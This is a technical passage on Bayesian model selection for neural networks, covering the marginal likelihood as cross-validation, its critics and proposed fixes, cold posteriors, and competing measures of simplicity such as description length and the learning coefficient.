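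However, ordinary training doesn't always balance the weights well enough. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network that nobody had rescaled, the standard method gave an average confidence of 53% and an accuracy of 77%. The repair raised the average confidence to 64% and barely changed the accuracy. For ResNets on CIFAR-100, where Pal and Rai used only the last layer, the trained weights were already close to the standard form and the repair made little difference.

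The repair works only for ReLUs and similar units, and not across normalisation layers, so it doesn't extend to most transformers. Normalisation also makes the underlying problem worse. If only the direction of the weights affects the function, the exact marginal likelihood is the same for every prior width, as shown earlier, but the Laplace estimate peaks at a width proportional to the length of the trained weights. In van Laarhoven's model, the learning rate and the weight decay determine that length. A developer who maximised the estimate would therefore get a prior width that reflects the optimiser's settings instead of a preference supported by the data.

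## Whether the marginal likelihood selects models that generalise

The marginal likelihood measures how well a model predicts the training data one point at a time, using only the earlier points for each prediction. The usual argument for choosing the prior with the highest marginal likelihood is that a model that does this well should also predict new data well after training. That prior should therefore give the network that generalises best, meaning the one that best predicts new examples from the same source as the training data. This argument is disputed because the marginal likelihood includes predictions made early in training, from little or no data, and these may not indicate how good the trained network will be.

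### An average over every split of the data

The logarithm of a predicted probability is a proper score, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that it is also the only score of its kind whose running total doesn't depend on the order of the data. They then showed that the marginal likelihood is a form of cross-validation:

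$$\log p(D) = \sum_{p=1}^{n} S_p$$

Here $S_p$ is the cross-validation score with $p$ of the $n$ data points held out. It is the log predictive density of a held-out point after training on the other $n - p$, averaged over every held-out set. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses only $S_1$, whereas the marginal likelihood covers all $2^n - 1$ held-out sets with a single integral. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) describes the same average as a lottery that first draws the number of points to hold out and then the points themselves.

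### Constraints and kernels

The rotated digits showed that the marginal likelihood can favour a constraint when the training loss can't. Its main critics, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), accept this in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. Their example is data that lie near a flat surface of unknown dimension in a larger space. Maximum likelihood always selects the largest dimension available, while the marginal likelihood converges on the true one as data accumulate.

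The marginal likelihood's best-known practical success is with Gaussian processes, the priors over functions mentioned earlier. The kernel of a Gaussian process specifies how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. In a common kernel, the length-scale sets how far apart two inputs must be before their values are nearly unrelated. The function can pass through any data if the length-scale is very short, and can hardly bend if it is very long. The marginal likelihood has an exact formula here and usually selects a sensible value in between. Lotfi and colleagues describe it as the standard method for this task and say it works much better than ordinary cross-validation.

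### A vague prior that learns quickly

The cross-validation formula also shows how the score can mislead. For the three measurements in the straight-line example, its terms are:

| Points held out | Prior width $s = 1$ | Prior width $s = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| One | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Two | −0.67 | −0.65 |
| All three | −2.22 | −3.58 |
| Total | −3.41 | −4.74 |

As before, the wide prior has the lower total only because of its predictions without any training data, here in the third row.

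Fong and Holmes showed that a wide prior can make the marginal likelihood select the wrong model. They generated 100 points from a sloping line with added noise and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic. When the prior on the slope and the quadratic term had a standard deviation of 1, the marginal likelihood correctly selected the line. When they raised the standard deviation to 100, it selected the constant, with a log marginal likelihood of −158.8 against −160.8 for the line. Widening the prior further would increase this gap without limit. They suggest training on part of the data, such as 10% or 50%, before scoring the models on the rest. When they used 10% for training, this method selected the line under every prior they tried.

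Lotfi and colleagues don't consider sensitivity to the prior a defect, because the marginal likelihood is supposed to measure how probable the data are under the prior. They object that it doesn't measure what a developer wants to know, which is how well the posterior predicts new data. They illustrate the difference with measurements from a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean. One of their priors for the mean is deliberately bad, a Gaussian centred on 2 with variance 0.07. Suppose the true mean is 1, ten measurements average 1, and the alternative is a vague prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 100.

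The bad prior carries as much weight as about 14 measurements, so after the ten real ones its estimate of the mean is still 1.59. The vague prior gives an estimate of 1.00 and clearly predicts better. Yet the marginal likelihood favours the bad prior by a factor of 13. If the first measurement is exactly 1, the bad prior gives it 61 times the density the vague prior does. Given that measurement, the vague prior gives the other nine a joint density 4.7 times higher, which isn't enough to offset the factor of 61.

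This example also bears on a dispute about training speed. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020), Lyle and colleagues linked the marginal likelihood of linear models to how fast they train, and proposed the sum of the training losses over a run as a rough substitute for it in deep networks. Lotfi and colleagues object to the paper's claim that "models which train faster will obtain a higher LML" (log marginal likelihood). In the example, the vague prior needs only one measurement to reach a good estimate, but it has the lower marginal likelihood.

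Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of speed. If speed means a small total loss over all predictions, the claim is true by definition. If it means needing few data points to become accurate, the definition Lotfi and colleagues attribute to Lyle and colleagues, the claim holds only for models that start from equally good predictions. In later work on choosing architectures, Ru and colleagues (2021) gave more weight to losses late in training and found that this predicted test performance reliably.

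### Waves and image classifiers

Lotfi and colleagues next tested a case where the marginal likelihood could be computed exactly and the more flexible model was the right one. They generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, then fitted one model with nine frequencies and another with three. Both had a Gaussian prior of width 1 on every coefficient. The nine-frequency model followed the true curve much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the smaller model. When they varied the amount of data, the larger model predicted better from about 50 points onwards, but the marginal likelihood didn't favour it until there were 297 points.

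The failure was partly due to the prior, which did not reflect how the true coefficients shrank as the frequency rose. A nine-frequency model with a prior that included this shrinkage predicted well at every sample size and also had the highest marginal likelihood. MacKay's advice to treat such failures as a sign of a bad prior would have worked here if someone had thought of the better prior.

The experiments with neural networks had to use the Laplace approximation, which has known errors. Lotfi and colleagues trained 25 convolutional networks and ResNets of different widths and depths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then ranked them by marginal likelihood and by test accuracy. The two rankings agreed fairly well at a prior precision of 100. As the precision fell to 0.1 and 0.001, the correlation became increasingly negative, although test accuracy hardly changed.

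The Occam penalty explains the reversal. For each direction in weight space that the data determine well, lowering the precision from 100 to 0.001 adds $\frac{1}{2}\log 10^5 \approx 5.8$ to the penalty. A network with 10,000 more such directions than its rival therefore falls a further 58,000 behind it in log marginal likelihood, even if its predictions stay the same.

Immer and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.97 in 2021, which is consistent with these results because they tuned a separate precision for each layer. When Lotfi and colleagues did the same, the correlation became positive again. When they tuned one precision for the whole network, the correlation was positive overall but negative among the convolutional networks. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't determine how many precisions to tune. If researchers can choose the number only by checking test accuracy,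 the marginal likelihood loses much of its advantage over cross-validation.

In a separate comparison of six image networks trained on 250 to 45,000 images, the marginal likelihood correlated positively with test performance when the training set was small and negatively when it was large.

### Underfitting and overfitting

Tuning a prior by the marginal likelihood can fail in two opposite ways. One is underfitting, which occurs when the weights that generalise best are large but moderate weights fit acceptably. A prior wide enough to include the best weights must also include many that fit badly, so a narrower prior has a higher marginal likelihood and is selected instead. More data usually corrects this.

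Gaussian processes underfit for a different reason. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 data sets from a process with a length-scale of 4. Maximising the marginal likelihood gave length-scales that were too long on average, especially with fewer than 20 points, so the fitted functions were too smooth and underfit the data. The researchers attribute this bias to ignoring uncertainty about the length-scale, which is a form of overfitting the prior.

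Overfitting is easier to produce. A Gaussian process's mean function, the curve it predicts before it is given any data, is usually a constant. Lotfi and colleagues replaced the constant with a small neural network and trained its weights by maximising the marginal likelihood on 50 points. The model fitted those points closely but made confident, wrong predictions for the next 50. The Occam penalty did not directly prevent this, because it depends on the kernel and not on the mean. In effect, training had produced a prior tailored to the first 50 points, much like MacKay's "Sure Thing" hypothesis.

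### Leaving out the first part of the data

As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which omits the predictions for the first $m - 1$ data points:

$$\log p(D_{\ge m} \mid D_{<m}) = \sum_{i=m}^{n} \log p(D_i \mid D_{<i})$$

The early data still train the model but no longer count towards its score. In the example with ten measurements, leaving only the first out of the score makes the vague prior win by a factor of 4.7. In the wave example, leaving out the first 84 of the 100 points is enough to select the nine-frequency model.

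Lotfi and colleagues trained the 25 image networks on 80% of the training data, used 5% to adjust the spread of the approximate posterior, and scored them on the remaining 15%. The conditional score correlated positively with test accuracy at both high and low prior precision. The main exceptions were the largest convolutional networks, which were accurate but overconfident. Correcting their confidence improved the correlation.

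They consider their strongest practical results to be those for deep kernel learning, where a neural network transforms the inputs of a Gaussian process and its weights are trained to maximise the marginal likelihood. Scoring only the last 10% of the training data gave lower test error on small regression data sets, but the advantage shrank as the data sets grew. It also helped when they trained a model on one set of handwritten characters and tested it on another. Scoring only the later data points doesn't prevent overfitting, however, because the developer still optimises the score on those points.

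In a 2024 reply on ICLR Blogposts, *On Bayesian Model Selection*, Andreas Kirsch asked how this differs from using a validation set. He found that the code for the image-network experiment in the first version of Lotfi and colleagues' paper had mistakenly computed an ordinary validation loss. They corrected the error and reported the same overall pattern. Kirsch then laid the corrected plot over a plot of validation loss, and the points for the convolutional networks mostly coincided. He judged this by eye, but it is what one would expect if the approximate posterior was too crude for one held-out point to inform the prediction of the next.

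Kirsch and Lotfi and colleagues also disagreed about which score predicts test accuracy better. Lotfi and colleagues answered that the conditional score did better than validation loss, but Kirsch pointed out that this validation loss came from a single setting of the weights. The loss of predictions averaged over the posterior, which the faulty code had computed, did better than both. In the final version of their paper, Lotfi and colleagues say that this averaged loss and the conditional score correlate with accuracy to a similar degree. They also replied that the mistake affected one panel of one figure, that most of their experiments were exact, and that they never meant the conditional score to differ greatly from cross-validation. The conditional score's advantage is that its gradient can be used to tune thousands of constants at once.

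Kirsch argues more broadly that the right criterion depends on how the model will be used. The marginal likelihood suits a model that keeps learning from each new observation, because every prediction matters. For a model that stays fixed after training, he recommends a score close to cross-validation. In a test with linear regression on 64 inputs, he compared three models whose priors and assumed noise levels were all wrong to some degree. The marginal likelihood didn't identify the best predictor. The conditional version, which used half the data for training and half for scoring, identified it only after about 400 of the 500 data points.

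### Posteriors that work better when sharpened

One step in Lotfi and colleagues' procedure has no place in standard Bayesian theory. When they adjusted the spread of the approximate posterior, the best setting usually shrank its covariance by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. Errors in the Laplace approximation may account for some of this, but researchers have seen a similar effect with other approximations. A posterior with temperature $T$ is

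$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \left[p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\right]^{1/T}$$

Bayes' theorem corresponds to a temperature of $T = 1$. A lower temperature concentrates the posterior around its peaks, and for a Gaussian it multiplies the variance by $T$. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that deep networks often predict better at temperatures well below 1, which is now called the cold posterior effect. If the prior and likelihood were both correct, $T = 1$ would give the best predictions on average. The effect therefore suggests that the prior or the likelihood is wrong, or that the approximation to the posterior is poor.

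Wenzel and colleagues suspected the Gaussian prior, and later work has offered other explanations. Laurence Aitchison suggested in 2021 that the likelihood ignores how people build image data sets. If curators keep an image only when $S$ annotators independently agree on its label, the probability of that label is $p^S$ rather than $p$, so each image should count $S$ times. Data augmentation is another possible cause, because altered copies of one image aren't independent observations and it is unclear how the likelihood should count them. Izmailov and colleagues (2021) sampled posteriors with far more computation than usual and found that the effect largely disappeared without augmentation.

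The marginal likelihood used to choose a prior assumes $T = 1$. If the developer then predicts with a sharpened posterior, the score describes a different model from the one making the predictions. With squared error, sharpening the likelihood is equivalent to replacing the noise variance $\sigma^2$ with $T\sigma^2$, so MacKay's update for the noise can make the correction, but the usual loss for classifiers has no noise variance to adjust.

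### Models that fit the data exactly

Large networks can often fit every training example, which raises the question of whether the marginal likelihood can rank models with no training error. Linear models with more features than examples allow an exact answer. Let $X$ be the matrix of features for $n$ examples, and let $\theta^*$ be the smallest set of weights that fits them perfectly. As the assumed noise goes to zero, a Gaussian prior of width $s$ gives

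$$-\log p(D \mid s) = \frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) + \frac{1}{2}\log\det(XX^\top) + \frac{\|\theta^*\|^2}{2s^2}$$

The best width is $s^2 = \|\theta^*\|^2/n$. Substituting it, multiplying by $2/n$ and dropping constants leaves

$$\log\|\theta^*\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\log\det(XX^\top) - \log n$$

Lower values of the interpolating information criterion are better. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (Hu and Hodgkinson, 2026) extends the criterion from the squared penalty to others. The criterion's first term measures the size of the weights, and the second measures how sharply the loss rises around the solution. Adding features lets smaller weights fit the data, which lowers the first term, but it also raises the second.

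The experiments varied the number of random wave-shaped features on eight data sets and compared the criterion with test error. With the squared penalty, the rank correlation was 0.80 on a set of facial temperature measurements and at least 0.98 on the other seven. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because if test error falls steadily as features are added, any other quantity that falls steadily will have a perfect rank correlation with it, including the criterion's first term alone. A check with polynomial features on the temperature data, where the models predicted badly, was more convincing because the criterion didn't keep falling and roughly followed the test error.

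The approach fails for penalties that sum the $p$-th powers of the weights, with $p$ above 2, once the number of features exceeds $np/(p-2)$, where $n$ is the number of examples. For $p = 3$, the limit is three features per example. Above the limit, the marginal likelihood is highest when the prior concentrates on the fitted solution. Hu and Hodgkinson compare this to the cold posterior effect and regard it as a failure of the method.

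Very large models can predict well, which can seem to conflict with the marginal likelihood's penalty on flexibility. As a model grows, its test error often peaks when it has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. *Bayesian Double Descent* (Polson and Sokolov, 2025) argues that the prior on the weights causes this second fall by constraining parameters that the data don't determine. Its worked example is a polynomial fitted to 20 points, so the explanation is plausible for deep networks but has not yet been tested on them.

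### What a high marginal likelihood guarantees

A theorem by Germain and colleagues (2016), which Lotfi and colleagues discuss, gives the marginal likelihood a definite link to generalisation. If the loss on any example lies between 0 and $b$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the expected loss on a new example, for weights drawn at random from the posterior, is at most

$$\frac{b}{1 - e^{-b}}\left[1 - \left(p(D)\,\delta\right)^{1/n}\right]$$

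A high marginal likelihood therefore gives a low upper bound on the error. When the marginal likelihood is low, the bound is high, but the actual error may be far below it, as with the vague prior. The theorem also requires a prior chosen before seeing the data and the exact marginal likelihood, which nobody can compute for a deep network.

A developer who compares $k$ priors can keep the guarantee by replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/k$, which adds $(\log k)/n$ to the bound on the loss per example. Lotfi and colleagues note that tuning a continuous constant means comparing infinitely many priors, so the guarantee disappears. Rounding each constant to one of ten preset values would restore it. For the roughly 400 constants that Immer and colleagues tuned on 50,000 images, this would add only about 0.02 per image. Tuning a separate prior width for each of a million weights would add 46 per image,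 far more than the loss of 2.3 from guessing at random among ten classes. By this estimate, tuning a few hundred constants is fairly safe with that much data, but tuning one for every weight has no useful guarantee.

The guarantee also applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data, so it would not cover the test with swapped subjects and objects, on which the 100 copies of BERT scored differently.

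## What it means for a solution to be simple

Many researchers expect training to find simple solutions, but they measure simplicity in different ways. Four measures are common:

| Measure | Definition | Simpler means |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | Number of bits needed to state the network in a chosen code | Smaller |
| Weight norm | Sum of the squared weights, or of their absolute values | Smaller |
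| Share of weight space | Prior probability of all the weight settings that compute the same function | Larger |
| Learning coefficient | How fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the tolerated loss falls | Smaller |

Different measures of simplicity can rank the same two networks in opposite orders, so a claim that a prior favours simple networks is incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

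### Counting bits

The ideal behind description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A million zeros have a very short program, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly don't. No general procedure can compute this number, so in practice researchers use a more limited code. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, look for the network $H$ that minimises

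$$|H| + |D:H|$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the network, and the second is the number needed to encode the data given the network. An efficient code uses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for an outcome to which the network gives probability $p$, so the second term is the usual training loss in different units.

The first term is the negative logarithm of a prior. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the values of $2^{-|H|}$ over all networks add up to at most one, so they can serve as prior probabilities. Minimising the sum then gives the MAP estimate. Because the code covers a countable list of networks, each has a probability rather than a density, and changing coordinates doesn't change the estimate.

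Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction. The numerator and denominator each take $2k + 1$ bits, where $k$ is the number of binary digits, and the sign takes one more. The weight 2/5 therefore takes $1 + 5 + 7 = 13$ bits. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same code and compares the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. The weight 0.1 is 1/10 and takes 13 bits, while 0.02234 is 1117/50,000 and takes 57, although it is smaller and its squared penalty would be lower. In principle, the digits of one tiny weight could store the whole training set while adding almost nothing to the norm.

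The two measures can also lead to different predictions. Suppose we know that a line $y = a + bx$ passes through the point $(3, 4)$, so any weights with $a + 3b = 4$ fit. A very weak squared penalty selects $a = 0.4$ and $b = 1.2$, whose squares add to 1.6, and this line takes 28 bits to describe. The line with $a = b = 1$ has a larger sum of squares, 2, but takes only 14 bits, the fewest possible for this code. At $x = 10$, the line with the lowest norm predicts 12.4 and the line with the shortest description predicts 11.

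### The parameter-function map

The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function that the network then computes. Drawing weights at random from a prior $p(w)$ gives a function $f$ with probability

$$P(f) = \int_{\{w\,:\,f_w = f\}} p(w)\, dw$$

If the prior is uniform over a box of parameters, $P(f)$ is the share of the box's volume where the network computes $f$. For a classifier with definite outputs, the marginal likelihood is the sum of $P(f)$ over every function that fits the training labels.

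A single artificial neuron shows how uneven these shares can be. Suppose its two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and its output is the sign of $c + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with $c$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ drawn independently from the same Gaussian centred on zero. There are 16 functions from two such inputs to an output of $+1$ or $-1$. The six that ignore at least one input, such as "always $+1$" or "copy $x_1$", each have a probability of 10.8%. The eight that resemble "and" or "or" each have a probability of 4.4%. The last two, "the inputs differ" and "the inputs are equal", have a probability of zero because no weights produce them.

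Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, measured what share of random parameter settings produced each function in a larger network. With seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output, there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. If all were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost never repeat a function. But some functions recurred often, and all the common ones were simple by Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure based on how well a compression algorithm shortens the list of outputs. A formula that fits the observed frequencies suggests that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws can cover only about ten orders of magnitude.

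To explain the pattern, Valle Pérez and colleagues apply a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for input-output maps in general:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-\alpha \tilde{K}(f) + \beta}$$

Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the network but not on $f$. If $\alpha = 1$, each additional bit of complexity halves the highest probability that a function can have.

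The reasoning behind the bound is short. Anyone who knows the map can work out every function's probability and build an efficient code, in which $f$ takes about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits. A program for $f$ therefore needs only a description of the map and this codeword, so

$$K(f) \le K(\text{map}) + \log_2\frac{1}{P(f)} + \text{constant}$$

Rearranging gives the bound with $\alpha = 1$. A function with a high probability has a short codeword and can't be complex.

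Valle Pérez and colleagues list five conditions:

1. The map itself must be much simpler than a typical function it produces. A program for the map only has to read in the weights and run the network, so this holds for ordinary architectures with enough inputs.
2. There must be many more weight settings than functions.
3. The number of functions must be large.
4. The map must be nonlinear.
5. The functions must not be mostly pseudorandom, like the digits of π, which have a short program but look complex to a compression algorithm.

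They consider the fifth the least understood. As evidence for it, they report finding no function with both high probability and high measured complexity.

The evidence for bias comes from the sampling experiment, not from the bound. The bound is only an upper limit, and a map that gave all $2^{128}$ functions the same probability would also satisfy it.

The bound also doesn't imply that simple functions are likely. "The inputs differ" is about as easy to state as "both inputs are $+1$", yet a single neuron can't compute it, however many other inputs the neuron has. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that a function drawn at random usually has a probability close to the bound. But a simple function whose probability is far below the bound would seldom appear in a random sample, so sampling can't show how many such functions there are. A developer who hopes a network will learn a particular simple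 function can't infer from the bound that it is likely to.

### Volume near a solution

Two regions of weight space can reach the same loss but differ in how much room they leave for error around their best weights. The learning coefficient measures this room. Let $K(w)$ now stand for the expected loss at $w$ minus the lowest possible loss, and let $v(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of all weights with $K(w) \le \varepsilon$. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, under mild conditions

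$$v(\varepsilon) \sim C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1} \qquad \text{as } \varepsilon \to 0$$

for some constant $C$. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. (In this section, $\lambda$ never means the strength of a penalty.)

For one weight with $K = w^2$, the near-optimal weights form an interval of length $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With $d$ weights and a bowl-shaped loss, each weight contributes 1/2, so $\lambda = d/2$. Levine contrasts this with $K = a^2b^2$, which is zero along both axes, so the near-optimal region is a cross. Here $\lambda$ is still 1/2 despite the second weight, with $m = 2$. On the square where both weights lie between $-1$ and $1$, 5.6% of the area is near-optimal at a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. For the bowl $a^2 + b^2$, only 0.008% is, about 700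 times less.

The one-unit network $f(x) = c\max(0, ax)$ from the discussion of the Laplace estimate behaves in the same way. When the correct output is $x$, its loss is proportional to $(ac - 1)^2$. Only movement away from the curve of best weights raises the loss, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 rather than 1. Multiplying $a$ by 3 and dividing $c$ by 3 changed the Laplace estimate, but such a rescaling can't change $\lambda$, because it multiplies volumes by a fixed factor and doesn't affect the exponent.

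Nobody can work out $\lambda$ by hand for a large network, so researchers estimate it by sampling, usually with the Langevin method described earlier. They raise the likelihood to the power $1/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, which broadens the posterior, and then draw weights from this posterior near the trained network. On average, the total loss of these draws exceeds the minimum by about $\lambda \log n$. With 10,000 examples, $\log n \approx 9.21$, so an excess of 276 gives $\lambda \approx 276/9.21 \approx 30$.

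### The free energy of a region

The learning coefficient matters to a Bayesian because it determines how much of the posterior a region receives. Suppose the best weights in a region have an average loss of $L$ per example, measured as a negative log-likelihood. The region contributes to the marginal likelihood

$$\int_{\text{region}} e^{-nL(w)}\, p(w)\, dw$$

Weights whose average loss is within $1/n$ of the best have a likelihood within a factor of $e$ of the highest. Worse weights contribute little, because their likelihood falls off exponentially. The integral is therefore roughly the highest likelihood, $e^{-nL}$, times the prior volume at tolerance $1/n$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$ if we ignore the multiplicity. The negative logarithm is the region's free energy:

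$$F \approx nL + \lambda\log n$$

The first term measures fit and the second is an Occam penalty. Watanabe proved a precise version for regions that match the true distribution exactly. Applying it to regions with different losses, as this section does below, rests on the informal argument.

Compare a simple region with a loss of 0.3 and $\lambda = 5$ to a more accurate one with a loss of 0.2 and $\lambda = 30$:

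| Examples | Free energy, simple region | Free energy, accurate region |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53 | 158 |
| 1,000 | 335 | 407 |
| 10,000 | 3,046 | 2,276 |

The posterior favours the region with the lower free energy. With 1,000 examples, this is still the simple region, although its loss is 50% higher. The posterior switches to the other region at about 1,900 examples, because the loss's contribution to the free energy grows in proportion to $n$, while the complexity penalty grows only with $\log n$. The switch is abrupt, with the odds going from about 75 to 1 in favour of the simple region to about 75 to 1 against it over the 100 examples around that point. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, describe such jumps as phase transitions and use them as an idealised model of how networks learn in stages.

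Counting parameters would give a different answer. The classical formula replaces $\lambda$ with $d/2$, half the number of weights. If both regions belong to one network with 1,000 weights, both have the same penalty of $500\log n$, so the accurate region is preferred at every sample size. Levine notes that $\lambda$ never exceeds $d/2$ and is often well below it. When the model can represent the truth, $\lambda$ also determines the expected excess loss of predictions averaged over the posterior, which is about $\lambda/n$, so a large network with a small $\lambda$ can generalise well.

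The formula drops a constant that can matter a lot in practice. Suppose one region's near-optimal volume is $0.001\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and another's is $\varepsilon$. The first region has the smaller learning coefficient $\lambda$, but at a tolerance of 0.01 its volume is 100 times smaller. The two volumes are equal only at $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, which corresponds to about a million examples. With less data, the posterior would favour the second region, despite its larger $\lambda$, if both fitted equally well. The width of a Gaussian prior also enters only through this constant, so the learning coefficient can't help a developer choose the width.

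### A code built from volume

Description length and the learning coefficient come from different fields, but a suitable code connects them. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, consider a sender and a receiver who both know a network's architecture. The sender states which distribution the network should represent, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and then sends the data in a code based on that distribution. Distributions that occupy more weight space get shorter codewords:

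$$\text{length} = \log\frac{\text{volume of all weights}}{\text{volume of weights within } \varepsilon \text{ of the distribution}}$$

A finer tolerance saves bits on the data but requires a longer codeword. The best choice is proportional to $1/n$, and Urdshals and colleagues prove that the message is then longer than the ideal one by

$$\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a bounded term}$$

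This is the same penalty as in the free energy. The two match partly by construction, because the code lengths are derived from weight volume. The proof also assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can represent their true distribution exactly.

A separate experiment avoids this circularity. Urdshals and colleagues compressed language models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion weights, and measured how far they could compress each one before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with larger estimated learning coefficients were generally harder to compress. When the researchers compressed models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. The result is also a useful check on the estimates, since nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer.

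### Do penalties keep an exact solution?

Abudy and colleagues compared description length with the norm penalties on predicting the next symbol in formal languages, where they knew the right answer. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as some number of *a*'s followed by equally many *b*'s. For each of six languages, they started with a small recurrent network (one that reads a string symbol by symbol and keeps a memory) whose predictions matched the true probabilities, and tested whether further optimisation would keep it.

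In the first experiment, a genetic algorithm started with a population of networks that included the exact network, made random changes, and kept the networks with better scores. The score was the training loss plus one of the penalties, or the training loss alone with a generous cap on the network's size. The table gives description lengths in bits, and the last four columns show how far each selected network's test loss was from the theoretical optimum.

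| Language | Length of exact network | Length after minimising description length | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*'s, then equally many *b*'s | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| The same, then equally many *c*'s | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched parentheses | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
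| Nested additions | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Fragment of English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The L1 and L2 penalties replaced the exact network in every case with one that fitted the training data better but had a longer description. For the first language, the L2 penalty reduced the sum of squared weights from 15.00 to 2.92, while the description grew from 139 to 600 bits. Low norm and short description therefore conflict in trained networks, as they do in the example with the line.

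Minimising description length left the first three networks almost unchanged. For parentheses with brackets and for the English fragment, it produced a much shorter network whose test loss was 2.0% above the optimum. The free-energy formula describes the same kind of trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. In the case with brackets, a separate search over the weights alone found an exact network of 490 bits. The shorter network, at 327 bits, saves 163 bits but needs 8.75 more bits to encode the training data. If that excess grew in proportion to the data, the exact network would become the better choice with about 19 times as many strings.

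When the search could change only the weights, the norm penalties worsened the results less. On the first two languages, all the methods stayed within 0.2% of the optimum, so description length had little advantage. The differences returned on the harder languages. For the English fragment, the gap from the optimum was 0.8% with description length, 12.7% with L1 and 39.3% with L2.

A third experiment used gradient descent on three of the languages, starting from exact or nearly exact networks. Networks trained with L1 ended 0.5%, 0.9% and 5.0% above the optimum, and those trained with L2 ended 0.3%, 2.1% and 4.4% above it. Networks trained without a penalty ended closer, at 0.2%, 0.1% and 1.0%. Abudy and colleagues used a single penalty strength, so weaker penalties might have done less harm. They couldn't include description length, because it jumps as weights change and has no useful gradient.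 The experiment shows that gradient descent with norm penalties can move a network away from an exact solution, but leaves open whether a better penalty would have kept it there.

The starting points also favoured description length. The networks for the first two languages and the exact network for matched parentheses came from an earlier search that minimised description length, so it isn't surprising that the same objective kept them. The hand-built networks for additions and English are a fairer test. Minimising description length cut both by more than half, with no loss of accuracy for additions and a small loss for English.

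Lan and colleagues had found something similar with an LSTM, a standard recurrent architecture. Their hand-built network handled every test string of *a*'s and *b*'s, up to 1,500 of each. A trained one, which had seen strings with up to 21 of each, first failed at 73. The usual objectives had lower values at points near the hand-built network, but description length was lowest at the hand-built network itself. This evidence comes from two-dimensional slices through weight space, so it can't rule out a better minimum elsewhere.

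The computation required is a serious obstacle to using description length directly. Each genetic search ran on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, even though the networks take at most a few thousand bits to describe.

### The choice of language

Any description length depends on the code. The code for the line through $(3, 4)$ spends 7 bits on a weight of zero, counting 0 as a one-digit number. Another reasonable code would use one bit to mark whether each weight is zero, and spend further bits only on the others. This change is enough to alter the choice of line:

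| Line | Sum of squares | Bits, first code | Bits, second code | Prediction at $x = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.4$, $b = 1.2$ | 1.6 | 28 | 30 | 12.4 |
| $a = 1$, $b = 1$ | 2 | 14 | 16 | 11 |
| $a = 4$, $b = 0$ | 16 | 18 | 13 | 4 |

The second code selects the flat line, which has by far the largest norm of the three.

A classical theorem limits how much Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of language. A program in one general-purpose language can run in another if an interpreter comes with it, so switching languages changes the complexity of any object by at most the length of the interpreter. This constant is negligible for very long descriptions, but it can easily exceed a few hundred bits, so the theorem doesn't help with networks that small. A language could even include a one-bit command for a favourite network, which would favour it in the same way as MacKay's "Sure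 Thing" hypothesis.

The length of a network's description depends on which operations the code can name briefly. For the task with parentheses and brackets, Abudy and colleagues allowed units that multiply their inputs or take remainders after division by three, because the exact network used these operations. The same network would have a longer description in a code without short names for them. Lempel-Ziv complexity has a similar weakness, since it depends on the order in which a function's inputs are listed. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several other complexity measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for a function, also correlated with the function's probability, although they detected different regularities.

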